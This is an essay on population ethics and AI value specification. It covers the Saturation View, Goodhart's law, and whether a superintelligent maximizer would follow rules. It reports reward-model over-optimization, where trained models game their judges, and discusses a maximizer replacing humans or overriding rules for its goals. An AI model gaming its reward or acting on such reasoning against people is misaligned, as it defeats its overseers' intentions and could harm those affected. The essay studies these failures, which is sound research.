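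He also thinks that most people offered an extraordinarily long life would prefer a wide range of wonderful experiences to the single best one on repeat, even with a guarantee against boredom. C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare suggested judging an outcome by imagining that you had to live through every life in it. On that test, people who prefer variety within a life would also prefer it across lives. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) had already argued that the value of a life isn't the sum of the value of its moments. In his example, a 25-year-old should prefer living to 75 over an even chance of living to 125 or dying at once, although the expected number of years is the same.

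In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum version of MacAskill (2026), Paolo Lammens argued that nobody can really imagine the guarantee against boredom. People think of repetition, feel how tedious it would be, and count that against the world, even though its wellbeing scores already account for any tedium. This seems to me the most serious doubt about the intuition, because no human has had an experience that stayed perfect on the millionth repetition.

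MacAskill's third argument is that experiences may be like works of art and achievements. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. Another commenter, JKM, objected that if a polar bear takes a route across the Arctic that no bear has taken before, and its wellbeing is the same as on any other route, the novelty doesn't seem to matter. The last argument is that valuing variety helps to solve other problems in population ethics. JKM pointed out that this supports the particular theory that solves them more than it supports variety itself.

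Baum and Owe (2022), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, trace a similar intuition to Aquinas, who held that an angel is better than a stone but denied that two angels must therefore be better than an angel and a stone. They also discuss a thought experiment in which a machine painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. The culture's disappearance seems bad even if every former member gains. Baum and Owe tentatively conclude that many kinds of diversity are valuable in themselves, but perhaps only weakly. If the value is weak, a machine that traded diversity against wellbeing at a fixed rate might still produce something close to a monoculture.

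### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill accounts for variety by changing how wellbeing adds up, rather than by adding variety to the ranking as a separate good. Every experience has a type, which depends on qualities such as whether it is joy or awe, how complex it is and what it represents, but not on how good it is for the person having it. The possible types form a landscape in which similar types lie close together. An experience adds intensity, in proportion to its wellbeing, at its own point in the landscape and at points nearby.

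A concave function then converts the intensity at each point into illumination, so each further unit of intensity adds no more than the one before, and eventually much less. The function is also bounded, so illumination approaches a ceiling but never passes it. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lamps. The first experiences of a given kind visibly brighten their patch of the wheel, but once it is bright, more experiences of that kind make little difference.

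Good and bad experiences light the landscape separately, and in the default version a world's value is the illumination from the good ones minus the illumination from the bad ones:

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*s*

Here *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) are the intensities of good and bad experience at point *s*, and φ is the concave function, which rises from 0 towards 1. *C*(*s*) is the most value the point can contribute. Since *C* adds up to a finite amount over the whole landscape, there is a limit to how good or bad any world can be.

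Suppose there are only two types of experience, discovery and companionship, and they are so different that neither adds to the other's part of the landscape. Each type can contribute at most 1, and φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). A machine has the resources for ten experiences. A discovery has a wellbeing of 1, and a moment of companionship has a wellbeing of 0.9.

| What the machine makes | Total wellbeing | Value on the Saturation View |
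|---|---|---|
| 10 discoveries | 10 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 |
| 5 discoveries and 5 moments of companionship | 9.5 | 5/6 + 4.5/5.5 ≈ 1.65 |

The total view favours ten discoveries, while the Saturation View favours the even split. Under the Saturation View, a world with only discoveries can't have a value above 1, however many it contains, but a mixture can approach 2. In MacAskill's own example, which has nine partly overlapping types, the value of a monoculture always stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

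The curve in these examples bends early to keep the arithmetic simple. MacAskill prefers a curve that stays almost straight until there are extremely many near-copies, so the second of two identical blissful lives adds almost as much as the first. He also suggests that each experience should cover only a tiny part of the landscape, so filling it would take something like trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. With both features, the view implies nearly the same conclusions as the total view about populations of familiar size.

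In a later post of replies to readers, MacAskill distinguishes his proposal, the Saturation View, from the idea that two identical experiences count as one. Under that idea, a perfect copy adds nothing, but a copy that differs only in the shade of a background object counts in full. The best future would then contain a huge number of lives that differ only in trivial details. On the Saturation View, such lives lie at almost the same point, so varying these details gains nothing.

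### What it solves, and at what price

The usual argument for the Repugnant Conclusion depends on making everyone equal at a low level of wellbeing. MacAskill rejects that step because it would remove some types of experience, which can make the world worse even if total wellbeing rises. He still accepts the argument's principles when the types of experience stay the same.

This works only if barely good experiences, however numerous and well arranged, can light less of the landscape than better ones can. Lammens called that assumption an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill's draft offers two defences. The first is that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, can't be barely pleasant in the way a bicycle ride can. The second is that the landscape is only a device for expressing our considered moral judgements, including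 that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. With the second defence, MacAskill concedes a good deal to Lammens, because the view then assumes the answer it was supposed to explain. He also accepts a version of the conclusion in which people's great joys and great sufferings almost cancel out, and says he doesn't find it repugnant.

The ceiling also prevents fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous value outweigh any sure good. Suppose someone can multiply their wellbeing by ten at a 0.1% risk of getting nothing, and can repeat the bet. After 50,000 rounds, the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10²², but the prize is 10^50,000 times the original amount. On the total view, every round was worth taking. On the Saturation View, the bets stop being worthwhile once the extra wellbeing could come only from near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance. If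 a sure outcome has half the highest possible value, it beats any gamble that has less than an even chance of success and brings nothing on failure.

The drawback is that the value of a life depends on who else exists. If distant aliens have already had enough experiences like yours, your happiness adds almost nothing to the world's value. Tobias Häberli objected in the forum comments that this is very hard to accept, especially since nobody can find out what distant aliens feel. MacAskill's draft replies that the effect appears only with vast numbers of near-copies, and compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which works well outside unusual conditions. Häberli answered that the Repugnant Conclusion also concerns vast numbers, so defenders of a theory designed to avoid it can't dismiss the theory's own large-number cases as abnormal. His answer is even stronger for a superintelligence,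 because a machine that can fill galaxies with copies would be working in those abnormal conditions.

An infinite universe makes the dependence worse. If it is varied enough, every region of the landscape may already be fully lit, so nothing anyone does makes a difference. MacAskill leans towards fixing this with infinitesimal numbers, so that another good experience still improves a fully lit region by an infinitely small amount.

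### Very bad worlds

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns suffering. If suffering has a ceiling, as happiness does, adding more of a familiar kind eventually makes the world almost no worse. In the two-type example, if the world already contains 99 units of one kind of pain, one more unit lowers its value by about 0.0001. A pleasure of 0.001, of a type nobody has yet enjoyed, raises its value by about 0.001. Creating both therefore counts as an improvement, although the pain is a thousand times greater than the pleasure. Häberli pointed out that torture is no less bad for the victim when others have suffered in a similar way.

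Removing the ceiling on suffering brings fanaticism back. There would be a limit to how good a world could be but none to how bad, so a tiny risk of enough suffering would outweigh any amount of happiness. A guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could rank above a billion billion galaxies of bliss that came with a tiny chance of enough lives barely not worth living. A machine with this ranking would focus on preventing the worst outcomes, however improbable, and at large scales it would probably act much like a negative utilitarian.

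MacAskill also considers setting the limit on how bad suffering can be much higher than the limit on how good happiness can be. Additional suffering would then count for little only when astronomical numbers of similar victims already existed. But some large and diverse population of suffering lives would be too bad for any number of happy lives to outweigh, and he is unsure whether that is a flaw. He argues that every ranking with a limit on badness has similar problems when someone uses it to maximize expected value. That seems correct, but the problems would be just as dangerous in a machine. If some process for creating new joys also caused pain of an already common kind, the machine would have little reason to stop it.

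It is also unclear whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill imagines a hell in which everyone endures a different torture and another in which everyone endures the same one, and he weakly feels that the varied hell is worse. He replies that readers who disagree can treat all suffering as a single type. With a ceiling, however, extra suffering would then sooner come to count for little, because every kind of pain would count towards the same limit.

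### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits no one. MacAskill answers that Variety is better because of the pattern of value in the world, and that a strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge apart from their effects on wellbeing. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life doesn't wrong the moments of that life that could have been slightly better. This comparison should persuade utilitarians, who already treat the boundaries between people as morally unimportant, but it won't persuade someone who thinks those boundaries matter.

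*The Reified Referent* develops Thornley's objection with two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In the first world, one has a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal, while in the second, both have the meal. Every experience is equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer either world, yet the Saturation View ranks the first higher. The essay concludes that only an imaginary spectator could have this preference. It also raises the concern that adding up wellbeing might require such a spectator, since nobody experiences a total. A commenter replied that addition is a choice of method like any other. The commenter is right, but when two worlds contain the same people, their totals differ only if someone's wellbeing differs, whereas the Saturation View can rank one world higher even when each person is equally well off in both.

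The view can also favour helping people for odd reasons. A reader of Forethought's newsletter summary argued that giving one person a single M&M could be better than giving perfect bliss to infinitely many people, if nobody had tasted anything like an M&M and that kind of bliss was already common. If whole lives were the basic units, the view would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones, which is a major reason MacAskill prefers to count experiences. Another commenter, Vitalik, suggested that the view would give extra resources to one tycoon instead of a billion people with similar, moderately good lives. MacAskill admits that this can happen, but only if the tycoon's life is different in kind and not merely better, and inequality never improves a world when variety stays the same.

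### A maximizer with a different target

A superintelligence that maximized value on the Saturation View would not fill the universe with copies of one blissful moment. It would also have a reason to ensure that experiences like ours continued somewhere, which a superintelligence that maximized only pleasure would not. But it would still have a use for all the matter and energy within reach, because illumination never quite reaches its ceiling and more resources could always raise it slightly.

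Existing humans would have no special claim to their part of the landscape. Because the basic units are experiences, the machine could fill the human region with digital minds that felt human joys while using far fewer resources. It would therefore have the same reason to replace people as a hedonist machine would. Valuing variety changes what replaces us, and perhaps makes the replacement easier to admire, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to leave us alone.

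Designers would also have to specify the landscape. MacAskill treats its types and distances, for now, as mathematical structures that produce the ranking he wants, and leaves open whether they correspond to anything independent. That is reasonable in a draft about ethics, but a machine would need an actual measure of how different two experiences are. If the measure gave too much weight to background colours, the best world would again consist of lives that differ only trivially. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the whole exercise, arguing that worthwhile variety is a by-product of people developing freely and that a theorist cannot calculate it.

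Even with a perfect measure, the machine might pursue a future that people wouldn't choose. MacAskill points out that a future of highly diverse and utterly joyful lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all the lives were human or inspired by humans, because most possible kinds of life may be those of alien or artificial minds. If the view is even approximately right, he says, the ideal future is "a very narrow target".

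## How a small error in a theory can cost most of the value

If the ideal future is a very narrow target, designers could choose a theory that is almost right and still miss it. The argument that a near-miss would be a disaster has four steps:

1. The theory and true value rank familiar cases in nearly the same way.
2. A powerful maximizer takes the world far away from familiar cases.
3. Out there, the theory and true value rank outcomes differently.
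4. The outcome that the theory ranks first therefore has only a small part of the value that was possible, and nobody can undo it.

"True value" here means the correct ranking of outcomes, whatever it is. Readers who doubt that a correct ranking exists can substitute the one they would accept after long reflection, and the steps of the argument stay the same.

The last step doesn't follow from the others. Two rankings can put different outcomes first even when both outcomes are almost equally good, and then the wrong choice loses little value. So the argument also needs a claim about how fast true value falls as the machine follows the theory.

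### Two goods and a hundred units

Suppose a machine has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, such as happiness (*h*) and meaning (*m*). Under its theory, an outcome's score is 0.51*h* + 0.49*m*. Moving a unit from *m* to *h* raises the score by 0.02, so the machine puts all 100 units into happiness and produces no meaning, even though the theory gives meaning almost half the weight.

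How much this costs depends on what true value is. Here are three possibilities:

| Split (*h*, *m*) | Theory's score | If true value is 0.49*h* + 0.51*m* | If true value is ¼(√*h* + √*m*)² | If true value is √(*hm*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60, 40 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| 80, 20 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 45 | 40 |
| 99, 1 | 50.98 | 49.02 | 30.0 | 9.9 |
| 100, 0 | 51 | 49 | 25 | 0 |

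If true value is 0.49*h* + 0.51*m*, the best choice is to put everything into *m*, which is worth 51. The machine gets 49, about 4% less. If true value is √(*hm*), the best choice is an even split, worth 50, and the machine gets nothing. With the formula in between, each good has diminishing returns but is still worth something without the other, and the machine loses half of the achievable value.

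All three formulas match the theory exactly at an even split and differ from it by less than 3% at 60–40. Someone who tested the theory only on reasonably balanced lives would find little wrong with it in any of the three cases.

Making the error smaller doesn't help much. A theory with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999 would still choose *h* = 100, and would lose everything if true value were √(*hm*). A theory whose weights are much further off, 0.6*h* + 0.4*m* when the truth is 0.4*h* + 0.6*m*, would lose only a third of the value. The shape of true value matters more than the size of the error, particularly whether plenty of one good can make up for having none of the other. A theory with the right shape and slightly wrong weights loses very little. If the theory is *h*^0.51 × *m*^0.49 and the truth is *h*^0.49 × *m*^0.51, the machine chooses a 51–49 split and loses less than a thousandth of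 the value.

Philosophers disagree about how different goods combine. A pluralist who adds up several goods ranks outcomes by something like the first formula. Someone who thinks endless pleasure without love or understanding is worth almost nothing ranks them by something closer to √(*hm*).

### Agreement that runs out

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that people with very different worldviews agree about so much because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who holds the preference-satisfaction view will usually both want people to be healthy, although neither thinks health is good in itself. We can infer little from that agreement about what each would want once everyone is healthy.

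Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two moral views that each list improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists begin with eliminating easily curable diseases, then ending extreme poverty. Eventually, though perhaps only in a world very different from today's, the lists share no further items, and pursuing a future that is nearly ideal on one view rules out a future that is nearly ideal on the other.

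The main example compares a life optimized for pleasure with a life optimized for satisfied preferences. Someone with modest power to improve lives would make much the same changes under either view. With more power, the pleasure-optimized life might turn into an undifferentiated bliss in which the person has hardly any meaningful preferences left. People who hold either view would then find less and less to admire in the other view's ideal life, and might even judge that it was getting worse. So if one view is correct, a machine that maximizes the other could produce good results for a long time and then start to produce bad ones.

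They also compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. The comparison works only if nothing draws the walkers to the same place. Someone who believes that careful thinkers can discover moral truths would expect them to head for a common landmark. But a machine with a fixed theory keeps walking in the direction its makers gave it, even if there is such a landmark.

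*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* challenges the argument's first step, that different standards agree about ordinary cases. According to this essay, the most meaningful life is a constant fight against immense adversity for an important goal, so each unit of extra meaning requires giving up a unit of positive emotion, and not only at the extremes. This describes choices about fixed resources, but it is too strong as a claim about all lives, since illness and poverty usually reduce both. In the two-good example, a machine with 200 units can have more happiness and more meaning than one with 100, but once the total is fixed, more of one means less of the other. Most improvements that people agree on, such as ending a disease, enlarge the total. A superintelligence that already controls all the matter within reach can no longer do that, so it can only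 trade one good for the other.

The second step is hard to dispute, because familiar lives are unlikely to score highest on most of the main theories. Only a weak agent would leave the world roughly as it is by default. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world.

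### Errors that stay small and errors that take over

The third step is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains several mechanisms behind the law, using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart happens because the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but probably not the best ones. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the measure into a range where its old correlation with the goal no longer holds.

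The regressional effect has a simple formula when the measure equals true value plus an independent error, and both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove it. If true value and error both average zero, it reads:

expected true value = score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, on average half of a high score reflects true value and the rest is luck. A higher score still means a higher expected true value, so the machine never does harm by optimizing harder.

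Suppose a machine chooses among a million options whose true values have a standard deviation of 1. The best option is about 4.9 above average. If the errors in the machine's scores also have a standard deviation of 1, the option with the highest score will have a true value of about 3.4, or 71% of the best. This share stays the same however many options the machine searches. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the machine loses about half a percent of the best option's value. With errors of this sort, a nearly correct theory is nearly as good as a correct one.

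Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can instead eliminate the gain from optimization. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². Among a million options, the largest error will then be around 1,000, while no true value is much above 5. The machine picks the option with the largest error, whose true value is on average no higher than that of an option picked at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of true value and has sufficiently light tails, and true value has no upper limit, harder optimization raises expected true value without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the expected gain shrinks to zero as optimization gets harder.

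Maximizing a flawed measure of value can be worse than not optimizing at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to mean less of what matters. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimization remains useful if true value has a heavier tail than the error.

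It isn't clear which of these cases a moral theory resembles. Kwa and colleagues tested two language-model reward systems and found the results consistent with light tails, but nobody can sample outcomes and compare a moral theory's scores with the truth. They also warn that real errors are probably not independent of true value. A mistaken theory's errors are systematic. In the table above, the gap between the theory's score and √(*hm*) is 0 at an even split, 10.6 at 80–20 and 51 at the end, so it grows as the machine raises the score. Models with independent noise leave out this effect, which is called extremal Goodhart.

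People discussing this problem in ethics often say that "the tails come apart", a phrase from statistics that the blogger Scott Alexander applied to morality in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Grip strength correlates strongly with arm strength, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Alexander thinks happiness is similar because it is a bundle of correlated properties, such as positive emotion, subjective wellbeing and a sense of meaning.

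The statistics alone support only a mild conclusion. If two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.9, the person who ranks first among a million people on one trait will be about 4.4 standard deviations above average on the other, compared with about 4.9 for the person who ranks first on that trait. The person with the strongest arm would still have an excellent grip. The metaphor implies disaster only if the correlation itself breaks down at the extreme, as it would if perfect bliss left no room for meaning.

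### Goods that a theory leaves out

A theory can also fail by omitting something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but a shared constraint limits how much of them the world can contain in total. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

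Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its goal does include, and get a higher score. The proof doesn't assume that the robot is hostile to the omitted attributes.

A floor might be tolerable, and the second theorem identifies when it is disastrous. For a given level of wellbeing, consider all the possible states that are at least that good for the person. The theorem requires this set to be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds for every level if and only if optimizing any incomplete goal can leave the person arbitrarily badly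 off. More exactly, for any continuous goal that rises with each attribute it mentions, any omitted attribute and any level of wellbeing, optimization leaves the person at that level or worse if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

Diminishing returns are enough to produce compactness, given some technical conditions. Wellbeing and the resource constraint must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The benefit of slightly increasing an attribute, divided by the extra resources used, must never rise as the attribute grows and must tend towards zero. Each extra unit of an attribute must also use at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

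Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If nothing can go below zero, a machine told to maximize only revenue and engagement would raise both to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero. The total would be 14.1, which is 29% below the best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a state with plenty of diversity and wellbeing, and find that whichever two attributes the goal includes, overall value first rises and then falls below where it started.

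A 29% loss is unpleasant but not catastrophic. The theorem's losses can be arbitrarily large only if an omitted attribute can fall very far. A hedonist machine would reduce autonomy to its minimum if autonomy used resources that could produce pleasure. But that minimum may just be zero, as in a galaxy of hedonium, which would lose only the value autonomy would have added, unless the goods multiply together as in √(*hm*). A theory that valued only achievement and ignored pain would be much more dangerous, because there is no obvious limit to how much pain a machine could cause while building great works.

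The theorem applies only if the goal omits something that matters, so it can't show whether hedonism does. A hedonist will reply that a goal with one attribute is complete if only one thing matters. The loss also disappears in the model if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, or if people keep revising its goal while the robot moves slowly and efficiently. Holding everything else constant is hard for designers who don't know what they have left out.

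A theory can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on its way to a goal worth *M*, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state after reaching the goal. Suppose the designers mistakenly reward the intermediate state too, at only *M*/20 per step. If a round trip to the goal takes more than twenty steps, the agent scores higher by staying in the intermediate state forever. The same error could occur in a moral theory that values knowledge for its own sake, if knowledge is valuable only because it helps people live well. Even a small weight on knowledge could lead a machine to accumulate it endlessly and never use it.

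Marklund and colleagues have a more general result about how much information designers would need to provide. They suppose that a very capable agent maximizes a fixed goal over outcomes, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between what a random policy would achieve and what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. The number of bits the goal must contain about the designers' real preferences is at least the product of two factors. The first grows with how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The second is 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. If *p* is one in a billion, the goal has to describe roughly a billion safe outcomes, because the agent may find that most of them are impossible.

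The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other, which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes with equal value, but the groups are still independent. In ethics, this nearly assumes the conclusion, because a moral theory is meant to score every outcome with a short rule. If hedonism is true, a sentence or two of the right information would be enough to specify that rule. The theorem is therefore a strong warning to people who think value is complicated, but it gives a convinced hedonist little reason to change her mind.

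### What happens to over-optimized reward models

Experiments with AI systems can show how often an imperfect ranking fails when a system optimizes for it. A reward model is a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers train AI systems to produce answers that it scores highly. Asking people to check every answer is expensive, so researchers often treat a larger model's ratings as the true value of the answers and train the reward model on them.

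Gao and colleagues used this method in 2022. As they optimized harder against the reward model, the reward model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose and then fell. When they picked the answer the reward model scored highest out of many, the true score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β are constants for each reward model. The formula peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at *d* = α/β. Independent normal errors would not have produced a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models gave better results.

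The same pattern appears with newer methods. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using an AI judge that marked the answers against checklists. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that played no part in the training graded answers to a separate set of questions. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias couldn't cause this, because its bias would shift the whole curve without changing its shape.

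Ignoring a random part of each checklist at every step reduced the damage by making it harder for the model to rely on one trick. With about half the items ignored each time, the model's score on science questions still fell after its peak, but by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a steeper fall in legal reasoning. During training, a model's accuracy on 320 test examples dropped by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

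The most relevant result for moral theories may be from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained AI judges of creative writing. Training raised one judge's agreement with a reference model on pairs of stories from 60.0% to 83.2%. A story-writing model trained with this judge rose to a rating of 803 from the reference model, then fell to 501. A writer trained for the same time with the untrained judge reached 542. In seven of eight comparisons, the kind of judge that was less accurate on the fixed test trained the better writer. The reference model was itself an AI that had learned from readers' votes, so these results don't show what people would have preferred.

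Philosophers also test theories on fixed sets of cases, mostly thought experiments. If moral theories behave at all like these judges, a good record on such cases is weak evidence that a theory will hold up when a machine maximizes it.

More testing would help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how far designers can safely optimize a system against a reward model learned from *M* comparisons. The greatest true gain grows roughly with the square root of either log *M* or a budget for how far the system may move from its starting behaviour, whichever is smaller. If the system moves further than log *M* supports, it risks over-optimization. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely fitted the predicted curve. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, so a designer who has used a thousand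 comparisons would need about a trillion.

Fresh feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that when a reward model was trained only on an expert's numerical scores, each update corrected it, but the system over-optimized the new version within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was harder to over-optimize.

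The machines in all these experiments learned the wrong thing, so the results are evidence about what tends to happen if hedonism is slightly false. They don't suggest that it is false.

### The case that near-misses are usually harmless

A theory is safe if it ranks the right outcomes at or near the top, even if its scores are wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a measure that equals true value plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so no amount of optimization does any harm. A theory that scored everything at twice its true value would be equally safe. The paper adds that optimizing an imperfect measure doesn't always produce the familiar pattern in which true value rises and then falls. Under some conditions true value keeps rising, and under others it falls first and then recovers.

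Training a system on a measure should also advance the goal if the two correlate positively across the things the system might do, at least under the simplifying assumptions in the paper on natural language feedback. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of machines exploiting a faulty goal have been benign, and that designers could usually fix them. They also prove that a capable agent can be useful with an imperfect goal if it optimizes only to a limited degree. A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. As Forethought's essay observes, very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed for flight.

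A defender can add that a future can lose most of its possible value and still be better than the present. If the best reachable future is a billion times better than the present, a theory that loses 99% of that value still leaves a future ten million times better than today's. People who call this a catastrophe are comparing it with an ideal that humanity might never have reached.

This last point is correct, and it is a reason to use the word "loss" carefully. But it doesn't cover the case in which the goods are multiplied together and the total comes to zero, and it is little comfort to people alive now if the machine kills them to produce that better future. The other points depend on limits that a superintelligent maximizer would remove. Engineers could test aircraft and rebuild the ones that crashed, and developers could patch faulty goals because the machines were too weak to prevent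 it. A positive correlation across the things a system does today may not hold for an outcome that no system has yet come near.

The defence works best if value is roughly additive, so that a surplus of one good makes up for a lack of another. That may be true, but the designers would need to know it before they switched the machine on, and balanced lives provide almost no evidence about it. When *h* and *m* are both 50, for example, 0.49*h* + 0.51*m* and √(*hm*) both equal 50. The two formulas differ clearly only for lives with a great deal of one good and almost none of the other, and nobody has ever lived such a life at the extremes a superintelligence could reach.

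## Whether a careful maximizer would restrain itself

A maximizer could learn how much harm small errors can do and allow for them. Many utilitarians think a competent maximizer would keep its promises, respect people's rights and avoid drastic steps, because it would know that its own calculations might be wrong. If they are right, the danger comes from maximizing naively.

Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, compares the naive utilitarian to an archer who ignores the wind, aims straight at the target and misses. A better archer allows for the wind by aiming to one side, and hits the target. Similarly, someone whose rough calculations favour murdering a rival for his organs should remember how often such calculations are wrong and how reliable the rule against murder is. Chappell argues that, after this correction, breaking the rule has extremely negative expected value.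 The prudent utilitarian has the same goal as the naive one, but follows ordinary rules because doing so achieves that goal more often.

This works well when the stakes are ordinary. Suppose that only one in a hundred calculations favouring a rights violation is correct, and that each mistaken violation loses 1,000 units of value. A violation is then worth the risk if the possible gain exceeds 99,000 units. A commenter on Chappell's post similarly argued that if preventing human extinction has almost infinite value, prudent utilitarians might still endorse stealing money for AI safety research. Chappell's post suggests the reply that a utilitarian who behaves badly deters others from an ethics that saves many lives, so the possible loss is also immense. This gives a person with a movement's reputation to protect a good reason for restraint, but the reason is weaker for a machine that nobody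 can stop.

### Hare's archangel

The philosopher R. M. Hare's two-level utilitarianism is a detailed account of why utilitarians should follow rules. According to *Moral Conflicts* (Hare, 1978), people at the intuitive level follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, that their upbringing has built into their characters. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, and they use this thinking to choose the principles and settle conflicts between them.

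The best principle to teach may differ from the one that would do the most good if everyone applied it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a rule that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. This rule might do more good than a flat ban if people applied it honestly, but seducers would persuade themselves that it covered their case.

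Hare also uses the example of seat belts. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, a sensible driver always wears one, because she can't tell in advance which kind of collision she will have. A superintelligence that could tell would leave the belt off when it expected a collision of the second kind.

Hare accepted this implication. He imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would use only critical thinking and would need no general principles or good dispositions. Hare thought people should reason like the archangel to the extent that they resemble him, but warned that those who overrate themselves may end up as fallen archangels. Whether his theory gives a superintelligence any reason to follow rules depends on which of the human reasons for having them still apply to it.

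Haste is the easiest reason to set aside. People need ready-made principles because they often have to decide under stress, with no time to think. In a list that Chappell quotes, the philosopher J. L. Mackie adds that people are weak-willed and that very demanding standards are useless to them. A machine that can finish the calculation in time and always acts on the result has none of these problems.

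Bias is harder to dismiss. People "cook" their moral calculations, as Hare puts it, so someone who lies to get out of trouble easily believes that the lie does him great good and others little harm. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, calls this running on corrupted hardware. He argues that humans evolved to believe sincerely that the tribe would benefit if they seized power, so they need a rule against seizing power even for the good of the tribe. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, doesn't extend the rule to a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates. He wouldn't be alarmed if a well-designed AI with no third option judged it right to sacrifice one person to save five. He argues that power corrupts humans because of a biological adaptation, which wouldn't spontaneously appear in such a machine.

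That may be true of the lust for power, but machines can acquire other biases. When Gao and colleagues over-optimized language models against a reward model, the language models came to produce whatever the reward model overrated. A superintelligence that knew its own training had had this effect would have a reason to be cautious, at least until it had measured the bias and corrected for it.

Ignorance would shrink without disappearing. But ignorance about consequences mainly supports caution about means. A hedonist machine that wasn't sure how to build hedonium would run small trials first, and would then build it everywhere. Only doubt about what is good would make it hesitate over the goal, and a machine that is certain of hedonism has no such doubt. (A machine that divides its credence among several whole theories is in a different position.)

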